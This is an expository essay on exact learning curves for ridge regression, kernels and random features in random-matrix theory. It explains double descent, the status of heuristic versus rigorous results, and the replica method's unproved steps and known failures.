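# Heuristic derivations and rigorous proofs of learning curves in random-matrix theory

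## What is an exact learning curve, and what would it mean to prove one?

Supervised regression is the task of learning to predict a number from examples. Each of the n examples pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with a response y. The usual assumption is that y = f(x) + ε, where f is an unknown target function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A learning method turns the examples into a prediction rule, and the rule's *test error* is its average squared error on new examples from the same source. Noise in the new responses adds σ² to every rule's test error, so theorists usually track the rest, called the *excess risk*, which is the average squared difference between the rule's prediction and f(x).

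A *learning curve* shows the test error as a function of the number of samples, or of the number of features the model uses. Most classical results are rates. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, cite a typical one from Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who showed in 2008 that with n samples, a number of random features proportional to n is enough for an excess risk of order 1/√n. The rate doesn't specify the constant factor, so it can't be used to tell an error of 0.2 from an error of 2. An exact learning curve is a formula that gives the test error itself from n, the dimension d, the noise level and the model's settings, so its predictions can be compared with experiments.

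### Ridge regression, kernels and random features

The simplest model predicts with a weighted sum x·w. Stack the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns, and the responses in a vector y. *Ridge regression* picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i\cdot w)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The penalty λ discourages long weight vectors. Many papers divide the sum of squares by n first, so their λ is this one divided by n. Letting λ go to zero gives the *ridgeless limit*. If d is smaller than n, this limit is ordinary least squares. If d is larger than n, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit every training point exactly, and the ridgeless limit is the shortest of them. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to the same vector, which is one reason neural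 network researchers care about the ridgeless limit.

*Kernel regression* is ridge regression with x replaced by a longer, possibly infinite, list of features. The prediction depends only on dot products between feature lists, so we need just a function K(x, x′), called the kernel, that returns them. We also write K for the n×n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs, and k(x) for the vector of kernel values between x and each training input. The prediction at x is then k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

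The *random-features model* sits between the two. It is a two-layer neural network whose p inner weight vectors are drawn at random and then frozen, so only the second layer is trained. Each inner weight vector defines one nonlinear function of the input, called a feature, and the second layer is fitted by ridge regression on the p features. As p goes to infinity, the model approaches kernel regression, where the kernel at x and x′ is the product of a feature's values at those two inputs, averaged over the random inner weights.

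So all three methods come down to inverting a matrix built from random data, after adding λ to its diagonal.

### What goes wrong when n and d are comparable

The *eigenvalues* of a square matrix M are the numbers s for which Mv = sv for some nonzero vector v. A symmetric matrix such as XᵀX has d perpendicular directions along which it scales vectors, each by its own eigenvalue. The *singular values* of X are the factors by which X stretches vectors along these directions, and their squares are eigenvalues of XᵀX. If the smallest singular value is zero, X maps every vector along some direction to zero, and information about that direction is lost. A square matrix is *invertible* when none of its singular values is zero, so that one can recover v from Mv. A growing family of matrices is *well-conditioned* when the singular values, after a sensible rescaling, stay between two positive constants.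 An invertible matrix can still be badly conditioned, as is usual near the peak in the learning curve.

The *resolvent* here is G = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. Its eigenvalues are 1/(s + λ), with s running over the eigenvalues of XᵀX, so none of them exceeds 1/λ. It matters because the excess risk is a function of it. Suppose the true target is f(x) = x·w₀, with signal strength r² = ‖w₀‖², and suppose the inputs are *isotropic*: independent coordinates with mean zero and variance one. Averaging over the training noise, the excess risk is

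$$\underbrace{\lambda^2 \|G w_0\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(G X^\top X G)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

The squared bias is the error that would remain after averaging the fitted weights over many draws of the noise. The variance is the error due to fitting one particular draw.

Classical statistics keeps d fixed and lets n grow. Then XᵀX/n converges to the true covariance matrix of the inputs, which is the identity in the isotropic case, and with λ = 0 the excess risk is close to σ²d/n. This argument works for d = 5 and n = 10,000. Each entry of XᵀX/n is off by about 1/√n, which matters little when there are few entries. When d is comparable to n, there are about n² entries, and their small errors together greatly distort the eigenvalues.

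Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives an example with ten samples of ten independent Gaussian variables, each with variance one. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance is 1, but the sample eigenvalues in a typical draw are .003, .036, .095, .16, .30, .51, .78, 1.12, 1.40 and 3.07. This spread of three orders of magnitude comes entirely from sampling.

The remedy is to change the limit. In the *proportional limit*, n and d (and p, where there are random features) all go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed. Write γ for the limit of d/n. The spread of the eigenvalues then persists at every size, but its shape stops being random. Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved this in 1967. For isotropic inputs, the histogram of the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n approaches the density

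$$\rho(s) = \frac{\sqrt{(b-s)(s-a)}}{2\pi\gamma s}\quad\text{for } a\le s\le b, \qquad a=(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2,\quad b=(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2 ,$$

and is empty outside the edges a and b, apart from a spike at zero when γ is above 1. The spike holds a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues, because a d×d matrix built from only n examples must flatten at least d − n directions. At γ = 1/4 the eigenvalues fill the interval from 0.25 to 2.25. At γ = 1 they fill the interval from 0 to 4, which is the regime of Johnstone's ten-by-ten sample.

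The entries need not be Gaussian. Yaskov (2015), in *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, derives the law for independent entries with mean zero and variance one, provided that the share of the variance from very large entries vanishes as the matrix grows. The inputs need not be isotropic either. *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* describes the general case, in which the histogram still converges to a non-random limit that depends on the true covariance through an equation from the same 1967 paper.

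The law only describes what share of the eigenvalues falls in each range, though. A single eigenvalue out of d has a share of 1/d, which vanishes in the limit, so the histogram could converge even if the smallest eigenvalue were a millionth of its expected value.

### The simplest exact curve

Now take isotropic inputs and the ridgeless limit. For γ below 1 the bias is zero and the excess risk is the variance, σ² Tr (XᵀX)⁻¹. In terms of the eigenvalues s of XᵀX/n, this is σ²γ times the average of 1/s. Yaskov's proof supplies a quick way to that average. Let S(z) be the limit of Tr (XᵀX − znI)⁻¹, a resolvent trace with a complex number z in place of the penalty. It solves

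$$zS^2 + (z-1+\gamma)S + \gamma = 0 .$$

Put z = 0 and the equation collapses to S = γ/(1 − γ), so the excess risk is σ²γ/(1 − γ).

Setting z = 0 in that last step needs justification, and similar difficulties come up later. Yaskov's argument works for z with a positive imaginary part v, where the eigenvalues of the resolvent of XᵀX/n are at most 1/v in absolute value. This bound doesn't apply at z = 0, so the substitution is valid only if the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n stays bounded away from zero, which must be proved separately. Such proofs exist for isotropic inputs, so the answer holds.

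For γ above 1 both terms contribute. When there is no noise, the shortest interpolating weight vector is the projection of w₀ onto the space that the n training inputs span. If the inputs are Gaussian, that is a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space, and it captures on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of w₀. The squared bias is therefore r²(1 − 1/γ). The variance is σ² Tr (XXᵀ)⁻¹, the same calculation as before with n and d swapped, so 1/γ replaces γ and the result is σ²/(γ − 1). Together:

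$$\text{excess risk} \;\to\; \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2mm] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1. \end{cases}$$

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues state it in this form in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). The branch below 1 was already standard in random-matrix theory; they proved the branch above 1 without assuming Gaussian inputs.

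For Gaussian inputs, the mean risk is also known exactly at finite size, so we can check how accurate the limit is. Leo Breiman and David Freedman derived the formula in 1983 for models with no more features than samples, and *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) extended it to models with more features than samples. Subtracting the unavoidable σ² from their test error gives a mean excess risk of σ²d/(n − d − 1) when d ≤ n − 2, and r²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1) when d ≥ n + 2. Here are the limiting and exact values for r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

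| γ = d/n | Squared bias (limit) | Variance (limit) | Excess risk (limit) | Exact mean, n = 200 | Exact mean, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.253 | 0.278 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.37 | 4.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 5.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.751 | 0.763 |

The classical estimate σ²d/n gives 0.125 in the top row, which is off by a factor of two, and 0.225 in the second row, which is off by a factor of ten. At 200 samples the limiting formula is accurate to within about 5 per cent throughout the table. At 20 samples it is reasonably accurate away from γ = 1 but off by a factor of two near γ = 1.

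A rule that always predicts zero has an excess risk of r² = 1. With these settings, the fitted model beats that rule only when γ is below 0.8 or above 4/3. To the right of the peak, the risk is lowest at γ = 2 and then rises slowly towards 1. More data can also increase the error. With d fixed at 440, the formula gives an excess risk of 0.75 at 220 samples, 2.59 at 400 and 0.25 at 880.

The peak is at γ = 1 because the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law, (1 − √γ)², is zero there. Least squares reverses the scaling that X applies to each direction, so where X has nearly flattened a direction, the fit divides by a number near zero and amplifies the noise along it. In Johnstone's sample, the variance is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the ten eigenvalues, which is about 386. The eigenvalue .003 alone contributes 333. When γ > 1, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue moves away from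 zero again, and there are many exact fits, so the shortest one need not be long.

At the peak, where d = n − 1, n or n + 1, the mean error in Belkin and colleagues' formula is infinite, yet for Gaussian inputs almost every individual data set has a finite error. For d ≥ n, each diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the reciprocal of a chi-square variable with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that reciprocal is infinite when there are only one or two degrees of freedom, which happens at d = n and d = n + 1. A simulation at d = n will therefore return a finite average that does not converge as more data sets are added.

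A positive penalty λ removes the divergence, because no eigenvalue of the resolvent can then exceed 1/λ. In the isotropic case, Hastie and colleagues find that ridge regression with the best λ beats the ridgeless fit at every γ and every noise level. The ridgeless fit is still a useful test case because theorists can solve it completely and the point where it diverges is instructive.

The same peak appears when the horizontal axis is the number of features. Belkin and colleagues let the response depend on D variables and give the model a random subset of p of them. With D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1 and noise variance 1/25, the test error starts at 1.04 for a model with no features, climbs towards the *interpolation threshold* at p = 40, where the model first has enough parameters to fit every training point, and then falls to about 0.67 at p = 100. This is a "double descent" curve without the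 first descent. The random-features model also has a version of this curve, but its formulas are much longer.

### Four standings for a formula

Every result in the table above has a complete proof. Many learning curves in the literature look equally precise but have much weaker support, so it helps to sort them by what has been established.

A *heuristic derivation* is a calculation with at least one step that nobody has justified. The resulting formula may well be correct, but it is a precise conjecture. A single careful simulation can refute it, and many successful simulations support it near the sizes and data distributions tested. Agreement at n = 1000 with Gaussian inputs is weak evidence about heavy-tailed inputs, and there are no stated conditions for when the formula holds. Defilippis and colleagues give an example. In 2023, Simon and co-workers used non-rigorous arguments to derive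 a formula for random-features regression, which remained a conjecture until Defilippis and colleagues proved it under explicit assumptions.

A *conditional theorem* is a complete proof from stated assumptions, at least one of which remains unproven for the case of interest, so anyone applying it knows what to check. For example, Hastie and colleagues discuss very wide neural networks, which under some training schemes behave like linear models in a fixed list of complicated features. If those features can be replaced by Gaussian ones with the same covariance, the theorems for linear models give the learning curve. Hastie and colleagues do not expect this assumption to hold for every data distribution, and in the 2022 Annals of Statistics version they say it should fail for low-dimensional inputs. The unproven assumption can also concern the order of limits. In *The generalization error of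 random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2020) prove their curve for a fixed positive λ as the sizes grow, then send λ to zero to get the ridgeless curve. They conjecture that setting λ to zero first would give the same answer.

So the same formula can be proved in one setting and not in another. Defilippis and colleagues' theorem assumes a strong concentration property of the features, which they call restrictive and say many nonlinear settings will violate. The assumption is known to hold for features with independent, light-tailed coordinates, so the theorem is unconditional there. Their curve also matches simulations on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, very closely, but no proof covers those images.

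An *asymptotic theorem* establishes the formula in the limit, without an error bound at finite size. The isotropic ridgeless result is an example. For independent, identically distributed entries with slightly more than four finite moments, the excess risk converges to the curve for almost every sequence of data sets. This implies that the formula is accurate to any given tolerance once the sizes are large enough, but not that 20 samples, or even 20,000, are enough. The convergence holds at each fixed γ other than 1, so it doesn't cover d = n − 1, where γ approaches 1 as the sizes grow.

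A *non-asymptotic theorem* bounds the formula's error at given n, p and λ. Practitioners want such bounds, but the existing ones are often weaker than they sound. Hastie and colleagues prove one for the ridgeless fit with correlated inputs. With probability at least 1 − C/n^D, for any D, the bias and the variance are each within a multiple of C/n^(1/7) of their predicted values. The constant C is not given numerically, and it depends on D and on a number M that limits how extreme the covariance may be and how close p/n may come to 1. Because of the exponent 1/7, cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes ten million times as many samples. Hastie and colleagues expect the true error to be of order 1/√n, and they prove that order for ridge regression with a positive penalty. *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022) proves stronger bounds in the proportional regime, of order 1/n for the variance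 and 1/√n for the bias.

The formula can be much more accurate than such bounds guarantee, as the Gaussian column of the table shows. At γ = 0.5, going from 20 to 200 samples cuts the gap between the limit and the exact mean from 0.028 to 0.0025, a factor of about eleven, while n^(1/7) grows by a factor of 1.4. Exact finite-size formulas would be ideal, but they need very special inputs. Gaussian designs are the classic case, and *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) adds matrices made of randomly chosen rows and columns of the discrete Fourier transform.

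It also matters whether the bound is additive or proportional. An additive error bound of 0.01 is useful when the risk is 0.75 but not when it is 0.001. Defilippis and colleagues bound the error as a fraction of the predicted risk. In typical settings that fraction shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors, so their formula remains informative on the part of the learning curve where the risk approaches zero.

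## How does the replica method reach a learning curve, and which of its steps are unjustified?

The ridgeless curve in the previous section came from the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Physicists can derive it without computing any eigenvalues by using the *replica method*, which also gives the curve for every positive λ. They treat the training data as the frozen randomness of a material and average over it. Samuel Edwards applied the method to rubber in 1971 and, with Philip Anderson, to spin glasses in 1975, which are magnetic alloys whose atoms interact with random strengths.

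The replica calculation relies on five unproved steps. Its answer for ridge regression is still correct, so we can do the full calculation there and check most of these steps against independently known results.

### From least squares to a partition function

Take the isotropic setting again, with Gaussian inputs whose coordinates are independent and have variance one, and y = x·w₀ + ε with Gaussian noise of variance σ². As before, r² = ‖w₀‖² and γ is the limit of d/n. Call the ridge objective the *energy* of a weight vector, and define the *partition function* Z at inverse temperature β:

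$$H(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i\cdot w)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2, \qquad Z = \int e^{-\beta H(w)/2}\,dw .$$

Dividing the integrand by Z gives a probability distribution over weight vectors, the *Gibbs distribution*. It favours low energies more strongly as β grows, and as β → ∞ it concentrates at the ridge solution ŵ. Completing the square gives H(w) = H(ŵ) + (w − ŵ)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(w − ŵ), so the Gibbs distribution is Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance G/β, where G is the resolvent.

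Physicists want log Z because its derivatives are averages over the Gibbs distribution. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), for example, adds a multiple of the test error to the energy and recovers the test error by differentiating log Z with respect to the multiplier.

log Z depends on the data set, though, and the method's first unproved step is to assume that (1/n) log Z *concentrates*, meaning that for large n nearly every data set gives a value close to the average. *Asymptotic errors for convex penalized linear regression beyond Gaussian matrices* (2020) treats this as a known fact for its class of models. For ridge regression it follows from the explicit Gaussian integral. Up to a constant, log Z is −½ log det(XᵀX + λI) − βH(ŵ)/2, and with Gaussian data, standard inequalities show that both terms, divided by n, barely vary.

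Z itself doesn't concentrate. Bordelon, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, explain the difference with coin flips. Start with 1 and double it for every head in 100 tosses. The mean result is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, but a typical result is about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, because a few rare runs with many heads dominate the mean. In the same way, at large β the average of Z mostly reflects freak data sets whose noise happened to be almost zero. So we need the average of log Z, and logarithms are hard to average. The replica method replaces the logarithm with powers, using

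$$\log Z = \lim_{m\to 0}\frac{Z^m - 1}{m}.$$

### The calculation

When m is a whole number, Zᵐ is an integral over m weight vectors w₁, …, w_m, the *replicas*, all fitted to the same data. Write u_a = w_a − w₀ for the error of copy a. Then

$$Z^m = \int \prod_{a=1}^m du_a\, \exp\Big[-\tfrac{\beta\lambda}{2}\sum_a \|u_a + w_0\|^2 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a (x_i\cdot u_a - \varepsilon_i)^2\Big].$$

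With the logarithm gone, averaging over the data is easy. For a single example, the m numbers x·u_a − ε are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances Q_ab + σ², where Q_ab = u_a·u_b is the *overlap* between copies a and b. A standard Gaussian integral gives the average as det(I + βQ + βσ²11ᵀ)^(−1/2), where 1 is a column of m ones, and the n independent examples raise it to the n-th power. Averaging therefore couples the copies, which Steinberg, Adomaityte and colleagues describe in *Replica method for computational problems with randomness* as independent replicas in one random landscape becoming interacting replicas.

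The integrand now depends on the md coordinates of the copies only through the overlaps and the products R_a = u_a·w₀, so we can integrate over those m(m + 3)/2 numbers instead. The change of variables brings in the volume of all sets of vectors with the given overlaps, which is proportional to det(Q − RRᵀ/r²) raised to the power (d − m − 2)/2. To leading order,

$$\langle Z^m\rangle \propto \int dQ\,dR\; e^{A(Q,R)},$$

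$$A = -\tfrac{\beta\lambda}{2}\sum_a (Q_{aa} + 2R_a + r^2) - \tfrac n2 \log\det(I + \beta Q + \beta\sigma^2 11^\top) + \tfrac d2 \log\det\Big(Q - \tfrac{RR^\top}{r^2}\Big),$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over data sets. If λ/n stays fixed as n grows, every term of A is proportional to n. For fixed m and large n, the point where A is largest therefore dominates the integral. This is the *saddle-point method*, and it is reliable at fixed m.

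But the identity for log Z requires taking m → 0 at a fixed data size, and then n → ∞. We took n → ∞ first, and swapping the two limits is the second unproved step.

To find the largest value of A we need to search over all m×m matrices Q, and to continue in m we need the answer for every m. The *replica-symmetric ansatz* cuts the search down to three numbers. It guesses that all copies are interchangeable, so that Q_ab = q for different copies, Q_aa = q + v, and R_a = R. This guess is the third unproved step. A matrix of the form aI + b11ᵀ has determinant a^(m−1)(a + mb), so A becomes

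$$\frac{A}{m} = -\tfrac{\beta\lambda}{2}(q+v+2R+r^2) - \tfrac n2\Big[\log(1+\beta v) + \tfrac1m\log\Big(1 + \tfrac{m\beta(q+\sigma^2)}{1+\beta v}\Big)\Big] + \tfrac d2\Big[\log v + \tfrac1m \log\Big(1 + \tfrac{m(q-R^2/r^2)}{v}\Big)\Big].$$

Here m began as a number of copies and has turned into an ordinary variable in a formula. Nothing stops us from setting it to 0.001, and the method does so, although we derived the formula only for whole numbers. This *continuation* is the fourth step without proof. *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles* (2023), which does a longer version of this calculation, calls it "non-rigorous but standard". Letting m → 0 gives

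$$\varphi = -\tfrac{\beta\lambda}{2}(q+v+2R+r^2) - \tfrac n2\Big[\log(1+\beta v) + \tfrac{\beta(q+\sigma^2)}{1+\beta v}\Big] + \tfrac d2\Big[\log v + \tfrac{q-R^2/r^2}{v}\Big].$$

Something odd has happened on the way. For whole m we wanted the largest value of A, but φ is linear in q, so it has no maximum in that direction. The method keeps only the condition that the derivatives vanish. Writing κ = βv, the derivatives with respect to q, R and v give, in that order,

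$$\frac d\kappa = \lambda + \frac{n}{1+\kappa}, \qquad R = -\frac{\lambda\kappa r^2}{d}, \qquad \frac{n\kappa^2 (q+\sigma^2)}{(1+\kappa)^2} = d\Big(q - \frac{R^2}{r^2}\Big).$$

The fifth unproved step is to take β → ∞ only now, after n → ∞, although ŵ is defined by taking β → ∞ on a fixed data set, before n grows. *Large scale analysis of generalization error in learning* (2020) explicitly assumes that both limits exist and that their order does not matter. Bordelon and colleagues remark that physicists take the three limits "in whichever order that is arithmetically convenient". In ridge regression the step is harmless, because β has dropped out of all three equations. It drops out because, under the exact Gibbs distribution given the data, each copy is ŵ plus an independent Gaussian fluctuation with covariance G/β. So v is Tr G/β, κ is the resolvent trace Tr G at any temperature, and q,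 the overlap between different copies, is ‖ŵ − w₀‖², the excess risk.

As a first check, clearing the fractions in the equation for κ and dividing by n gives exactly the quadratic equation for S(z) in the previous section, with z = −λ/n. The replica method therefore gives the same resolvent trace that underlies the Marchenko–Pastur law.

To put the result in its usual form, set ν = λ(1 + κ)/n. The equation for κ becomes a fixed-point equation for ν, and the other two give the excess risk:

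$$\nu = \frac{\lambda}{n} + \gamma\,\frac{\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad\qquad \text{excess risk} = q = \frac{r^2\nu^2 + \sigma^2\gamma}{(1+\nu)^2 - \gamma}.$$

The r² term is the squared bias and the σ² term is the variance. The equation for R implies that the fitted vector's component along w₀ is w₀/(1 + ν). With unlimited data and a penalty of λ/n per sample, ridge regression would shrink w₀ to w₀/(1 + λ/n). So ν is the penalty per sample that would cause the actual shrinkage if data were unlimited, hence the name *effective regularisation*. ν is always larger than λ/n.

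Multiplied out, the fixed-point equation is a quadratic whose two roots multiply to −λ/n, so exactly one is positive:

$$\nu = \tfrac12\Big[\gamma - 1 + \tfrac\lambda n + \sqrt{\big(\gamma - 1 + \tfrac\lambda n\big)^2 + \tfrac{4\lambda}{n}}\,\Big].$$

As λ → 0 with γ below 1, ν goes to 0 and the excess risk becomes σ²γ/(1 − γ). If γ is above 1, ν goes to γ − 1, the denominator becomes γ(γ − 1), and the excess risk is r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1). Both results agree with the ridgeless formula that Hastie and colleagues proved. When γ is above 1, some regularisation remains even without a penalty. At γ = 2, for instance, ν = 1, so the fit recovers half of w₀, the same fraction n/d that the projection argument gave.

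Here are ν and the excess risk for the same settings as before, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| λ/n | γ = 0.5: ν | Excess risk | γ = 1: ν | Excess risk | γ = 2: ν | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | infinite | 1 | 0.750 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.232 | 0.105 | 1.18 | 1.020 | 0.741 |
| 0.25 | 0.390 | 0.194 | 0.640 | 0.390 | 1.425 | 0.652 |

A penalty of 0.01n barely changes the risk on either side of the peak, but at the peak it reduces the risk from infinity to 1.18.

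Bordelon and colleagues reach the same formula through a slightly longer calculation that uses Fourier integrals to impose the definition of the overlaps. Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, obtains it as a special case of a formula for correlated inputs. Both give the inputs variance 1/d, so their λ corresponds to λ/d here.

### When whole-number powers are not enough

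The averages of Z, Z², Z³ and so on do not, in general, determine the average of log Z. Zirnbauer (1999), in *Another Critique of the Replica Trick*, points out that if a function of u has the correct values at all whole numbers, then so does the same function plus c/Γ(−u), for any constant c. The extra term vanishes at 0, 1, 2 and so on, but its slope at 0 is not zero, and the replica method obtains the average of log Z from the slope at 0.

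The log-normal distribution shows that two random variables can have the same whole-number moments but different average logarithms. Let Z = e^g, where g is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 20. Then ⟨Zᵐ⟩ = e^(10m²), and the average of log Z is 0. Define a second variable the same way, but with the density of g multiplied by 1 + sin(πg/10). Weighting the Gaussian by e^(mg) shifts its centre by 20m, and the sine repeats every 20 units, so for every whole m the sine averages to zero by symmetry, as it does at m = 0. The second variable therefore has the same whole-number moments as the first, but its average logarithm is 2πe^(−π²/10), about 2.34. Continuing e^(10m²) to m = 0 in the obvious way gives an average logarithm of 0, which is right for the first variable and wrong for the second.

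*Carlson's theorem* gives conditions that rule this out. It applies to functions that are analytic wherever u has positive real part, are continuous up to the imaginary axis, and grow no faster than some exponential e^(τ|u|). On the imaginary axis, they must also grow more slowly than e^(c|u|) for some c below π. If two such functions agree at every whole number, they agree everywhere. The function sin(πu), which is zero at every whole number, shows that the bound π cannot be raised. The theorem excludes Zirnbauer's extra term because that term grows like a factorial between the whole numbers, and it doesn't cover log-normal moments because e^(10u²) grows too fast.

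Ridge regression passes the test at any fixed n. The penalty keeps Z below (2π/βλ)^(d/2) for every data set, so ⟨Z^u⟩ grows at most exponentially in u, and its absolute value never exceeds 1 on the imaginary axis. The exact values of ⟨Z^u⟩ at whole-number u therefore determine the average of log Z.

The replica calculation uses only the leading behaviour of the averages for large n, though, not their exact values, so swapping the limits can give a wrong answer even when every other step is valid. For example, let Z = e^g + e^(n/2), where g is now Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2n. Typical values of g are of order √n, so the second term is larger for nearly every draw, and (1/n) log Z tends to 1/2. For positive whole m, however, rare large values of g dominate the average, and (1/n) log⟨Zᵐ⟩ tends to m². This formula is simple and equals 0 at m = 0, as it must, but its slope there is 0,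 so the replica answer would be 0 instead of 1/2. For real u > 0, the true exponent is u² above u = 1/2 and u/2 below it, so the formula found from whole numbers, which are all above 1/2, fails near 0.

Loureiro says that the method is heuristic because of two steps, the continuation and the swap of the m → 0 limit with the size limit, and that the other steps can be justified with some extra work.

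### Where the method has gone wrong

The supplement to *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* calls the replica method heuristic "but seemingly never failing". That fairly describes its record on convex learning problems, but in physics it has failed in two well-documented ways.

In the mid-1970s David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified spin glass with N spins s_i, each +1 or −1, and energy −Σ J_ij s_i s_j summed over all pairs. The couplings J_ij are independent Gaussians, here with mean 0 and variance 1/N. With the replica-symmetric ansatz, the solution comes down to one overlap q, which solves q = ⟨tanh²(β√q z)⟩ with z a standard Gaussian variable. At low temperature 1 − q is close to √(2/π)/β. The entropy per spin is −β²(1 − q)²/4 plus a term that vanishes at zero temperature, so it tends to

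$$-\frac14\cdot\frac2\pi = -\frac1{2\pi} \approx -0.16 .$$

The entropy can't be negative, because each spin takes one of two values and the system therefore has finitely many configurations. *The Replica Limit of Unitary Matrix Integrals* traces the first notice of the replica trick's failure to this negative entropy. The replica-symmetric prediction for the lowest energy per spin is only slightly off, at −0.798 against an accepted value of −0.763. A rough simulation could easily miss an error of under five per cent.

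The ansatz causes the negative entropy. At low temperature the model has many well-separated configurations with nearly the lowest energy. Two copies may settle near the same configuration or different ones, so their overlap takes a range of values that a single q can't describe. Giorgio Parisi's *replica symmetry breaking* allows a whole distribution of overlaps and removes the negative entropy. He still used continuation and the swapped limits, but mathematicians later proved his formula for the energy. Random couplings alone don't cause the problem. Steinberg and colleagues study a related model whose spins are real numbers with a fixed sum of squares, and its lowest-energy states are just two opposite vectors along the top eigenvector of the coupling matrix. Random-matrix theory solves this model directly, and they use the solution to test the replica method.

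The other failure comes from random-matrix theory itself. The eigenvalue density of a large N×N Hermitian matrix M with Gaussian entries can be found from the jump in ⟨Tr (z − M)⁻¹⟩ as the complex number z crosses the real axis. One version of the replica trick multiplies the trace by the m-th power of det(z − M), computes the average for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and continues the result to m = 0. But Zirnbauer observes that for every whole number m ≥ 1, the product is a smooth function of z and has no jump. The density values at these m are therefore all zero, while the correct density at m = 0 is a semicircle. Obtaining the semicircle requires information beyond the whole-number values.

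For the eigenvalue density, physicists know which saddle point to keep, and the method gives the semicircle. Correlations between nearby eigenvalues are harder. In 1985 Jacobus Verbaarschot and Martin Zirnbauer computed them with positive powers of the determinant and again with negative powers. The two calculations should agree when continued to power zero, but they gave different answers, and neither matched the exact result except for eigenvalues far apart compared with the typical spacing. *Exact replica treatment of non-Hermitean complex random matrices* quotes their description of the replica method as "mathematically ill founded".

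In *Wigner-Dyson Statistics from the Replica Method* (1999), Kamenev and Mézard traced part of the error to the assumption of replica symmetry. Let ω be the distance between two energies in the middle of the spectrum, multiplied by N. The replica-symmetric saddle point gives the correlation function 1 − 1/ω². Adding a saddle point that breaks the symmetry contributes e^(−2iω)/ω², and the sum is exact. Its real part is 1 − 2 sin²ω/ω², so the replica-symmetric calculation gives the correct average over the oscillation but omits the oscillation itself.

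Kamenev and Mézard's repair is only partial. Their derivation is valid for ω much larger than 1, and they describe its exactness at smaller ω as accidental. They also need the contributions of all the other saddle points to vanish as m → 0. Their argument for this uses a series that diverges when m is not a whole number, and they say that they couldn't complete the proof. Zirnbauer replied that the method remains limited to large ω, and that the exact agreement is special to this matrix ensemble, for which a theorem of Duistermaat and Heckman makes the saddle-point calculation exact. Later authors obtained exact results from replicas by other means, though *Exact replica treatment of non-Hermitean complex random matrices* notes that one such route did not address whether the continuation is unique.

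Learning curves for ridge regression require much less detail about the spectrum. The oscillation appears at distances comparable to the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. With λ proportional to n, the resolvent is evaluated at a distance from the spectrum comparable to the spectrum's full width, so it averages over a large share of the eigenvalues. For smooth quantities of this kind, *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) reports that the replica result is exact, but advises readers to check any replica result by another method, such as simulation.

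### Why ridge regression is the mildest case

The ridge objective is convex and has a single minimum, ŵ. Given the data, two copies drawn from the Gibbs distribution each equal ŵ plus an independent random fluctuation. In high dimension, these fluctuations are nearly perpendicular to each other and to ŵ − w₀, so every pair of copies has nearly the same overlap. Replica symmetry therefore follows from the model and is safe to assume. The table compares ridge regression with Gaussian data to the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at low temperature.

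| Step taken without proof | Ridge regression | Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model |
|---|---|---|
| (1/n) log Z concentrates | Follows from the explicit formula for Z | Provable, since the couplings are Gaussian |
| Whole-number powers determine the average of log Z | True at fixed n, by Carlson's theorem | Carlson's theorem does not apply, because the moments grow like a log-normal variable's |
| m → 0 can trade places with the size limit | Not shown by the calculation, but separate proofs confirm the answer | Not shown by the calculation, but a separate proof confirms Parisi's answer |
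| Replica symmetry | True | False |
| β → ∞ can wait until the end | Harmless, since β cancels | Not automatic, since the overlap changes with β |

For the third row, Loureiro credits Noureddine El Karoui (2013) and Lee Dicker (2016) with rigorous treatments of the isotropic case. Both used random-matrix theory rather than replicas.

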